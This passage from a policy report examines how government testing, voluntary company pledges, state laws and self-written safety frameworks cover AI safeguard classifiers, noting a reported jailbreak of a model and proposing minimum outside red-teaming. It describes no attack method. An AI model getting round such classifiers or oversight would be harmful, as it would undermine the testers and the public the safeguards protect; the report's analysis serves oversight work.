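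The order doesn't mention classifiers or other safeguards on the models. An agency could spend all 30 days measuring an unprotected model's hacking ability and never test the version with safeguards that the public will use. The safeguards also might not be ready to test. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, so a government tester who started a month early would probably have seen an unfinished system. The order's assessments also cover only cyber capabilities, so they wouldn't show how well a classifier protects against biological weapons.

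Outsiders can't check whether the framework fills these gaps. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalized it in August but didn't release it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

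The last question could matter a great deal for classifiers. If the framework prevented foreign governments from accessing new American models before release, developers would lose UK AISI, one of their best testers, and the public would lose the findings it sometimes publishes.

Conner's title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, although the order expressly says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Both descriptions could be fair, because the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline ten days after the order, so companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

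### What companies have promised

Anthropic's June 2026 offer goes further than the order by giving government testers early access to the safeguards as well as the model. The company also promises to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them too.

The promise to report jailbreaks fills a gap in the laws. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but a jailbreak that hasn't led to harm generally isn't one. The EU code's deadlines for serious incidents generally don't apply to such jailbreaks either, though a near miss may require a signatory to update its report to the AI Office. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 caused no known harm, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report it as an incident under either set of rules.

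Anthropic keeps a lot of discretion. It decides which models advance the frontier enough to qualify and which jailbreaks are significant, and it doesn't promise to publish the government's results or let the government publish them. The company says such rules should become binding regulation and apply equally to all frontier developers. It has a commercial interest in this, since its competitors would bear the same costs, but it is right that a voluntary promise doesn't constrain developers that haven't made one.

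In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, and the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. How much either helps with classifiers will depend on the details. An embedded evaluator would be very useful if they could read the red team's raw results and publish a summary, but would add little to an Illinois audit if they only reviewed the company's policies.

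### How developers' own frameworks score

The state laws rely on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so it matters how specific those frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

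Classifiers fall under "risk treatment", along with protection against theft of the weights and positive evidence that a model is safe. The median score in this category was 21%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, which means much of the weakness isn't due to unsolved technical problems.

To score well, a framework should pair each level of danger with a measurable level of protection. For example, a company might commit that once a model can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, it will release the model only if skilled outsiders need more than 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Readers could then tell whether the company had kept its word. The researchers found that companies instead tend to promise to develop safeguards later and use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions.

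A framework's score does not reliably show how strong a company's classifiers are. Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and they acknowledge that the commitments may not match what companies do and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic scored only 34%, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in its models seven months later. Conversely, a company could write an excellent framework and build a bad filter. The scores are also becoming outdated, since Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

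Companies can weaken a framework when they revise it. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become less specific over time without a clear explanation. The EU code and the Illinois law should make such changes easier to spot, because the code requires a changelog that explains each update and Illinois requires companies to publish a justification for material changes.

The state laws may also encourage companies to make vague commitments. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and Illinois will penalise such violations too. A company that promises 1,000 hours of outside attacks on every classifier and stops at 900 has plainly broken its commitment, but it could defend stopping at ten hours much more easily if it had promised only "appropriate"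 testing. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by setting a minimum, such as requiring companies to have outsiders attack the classifiers before release and to publish how long the outsiders spent and how many attacks succeeded.
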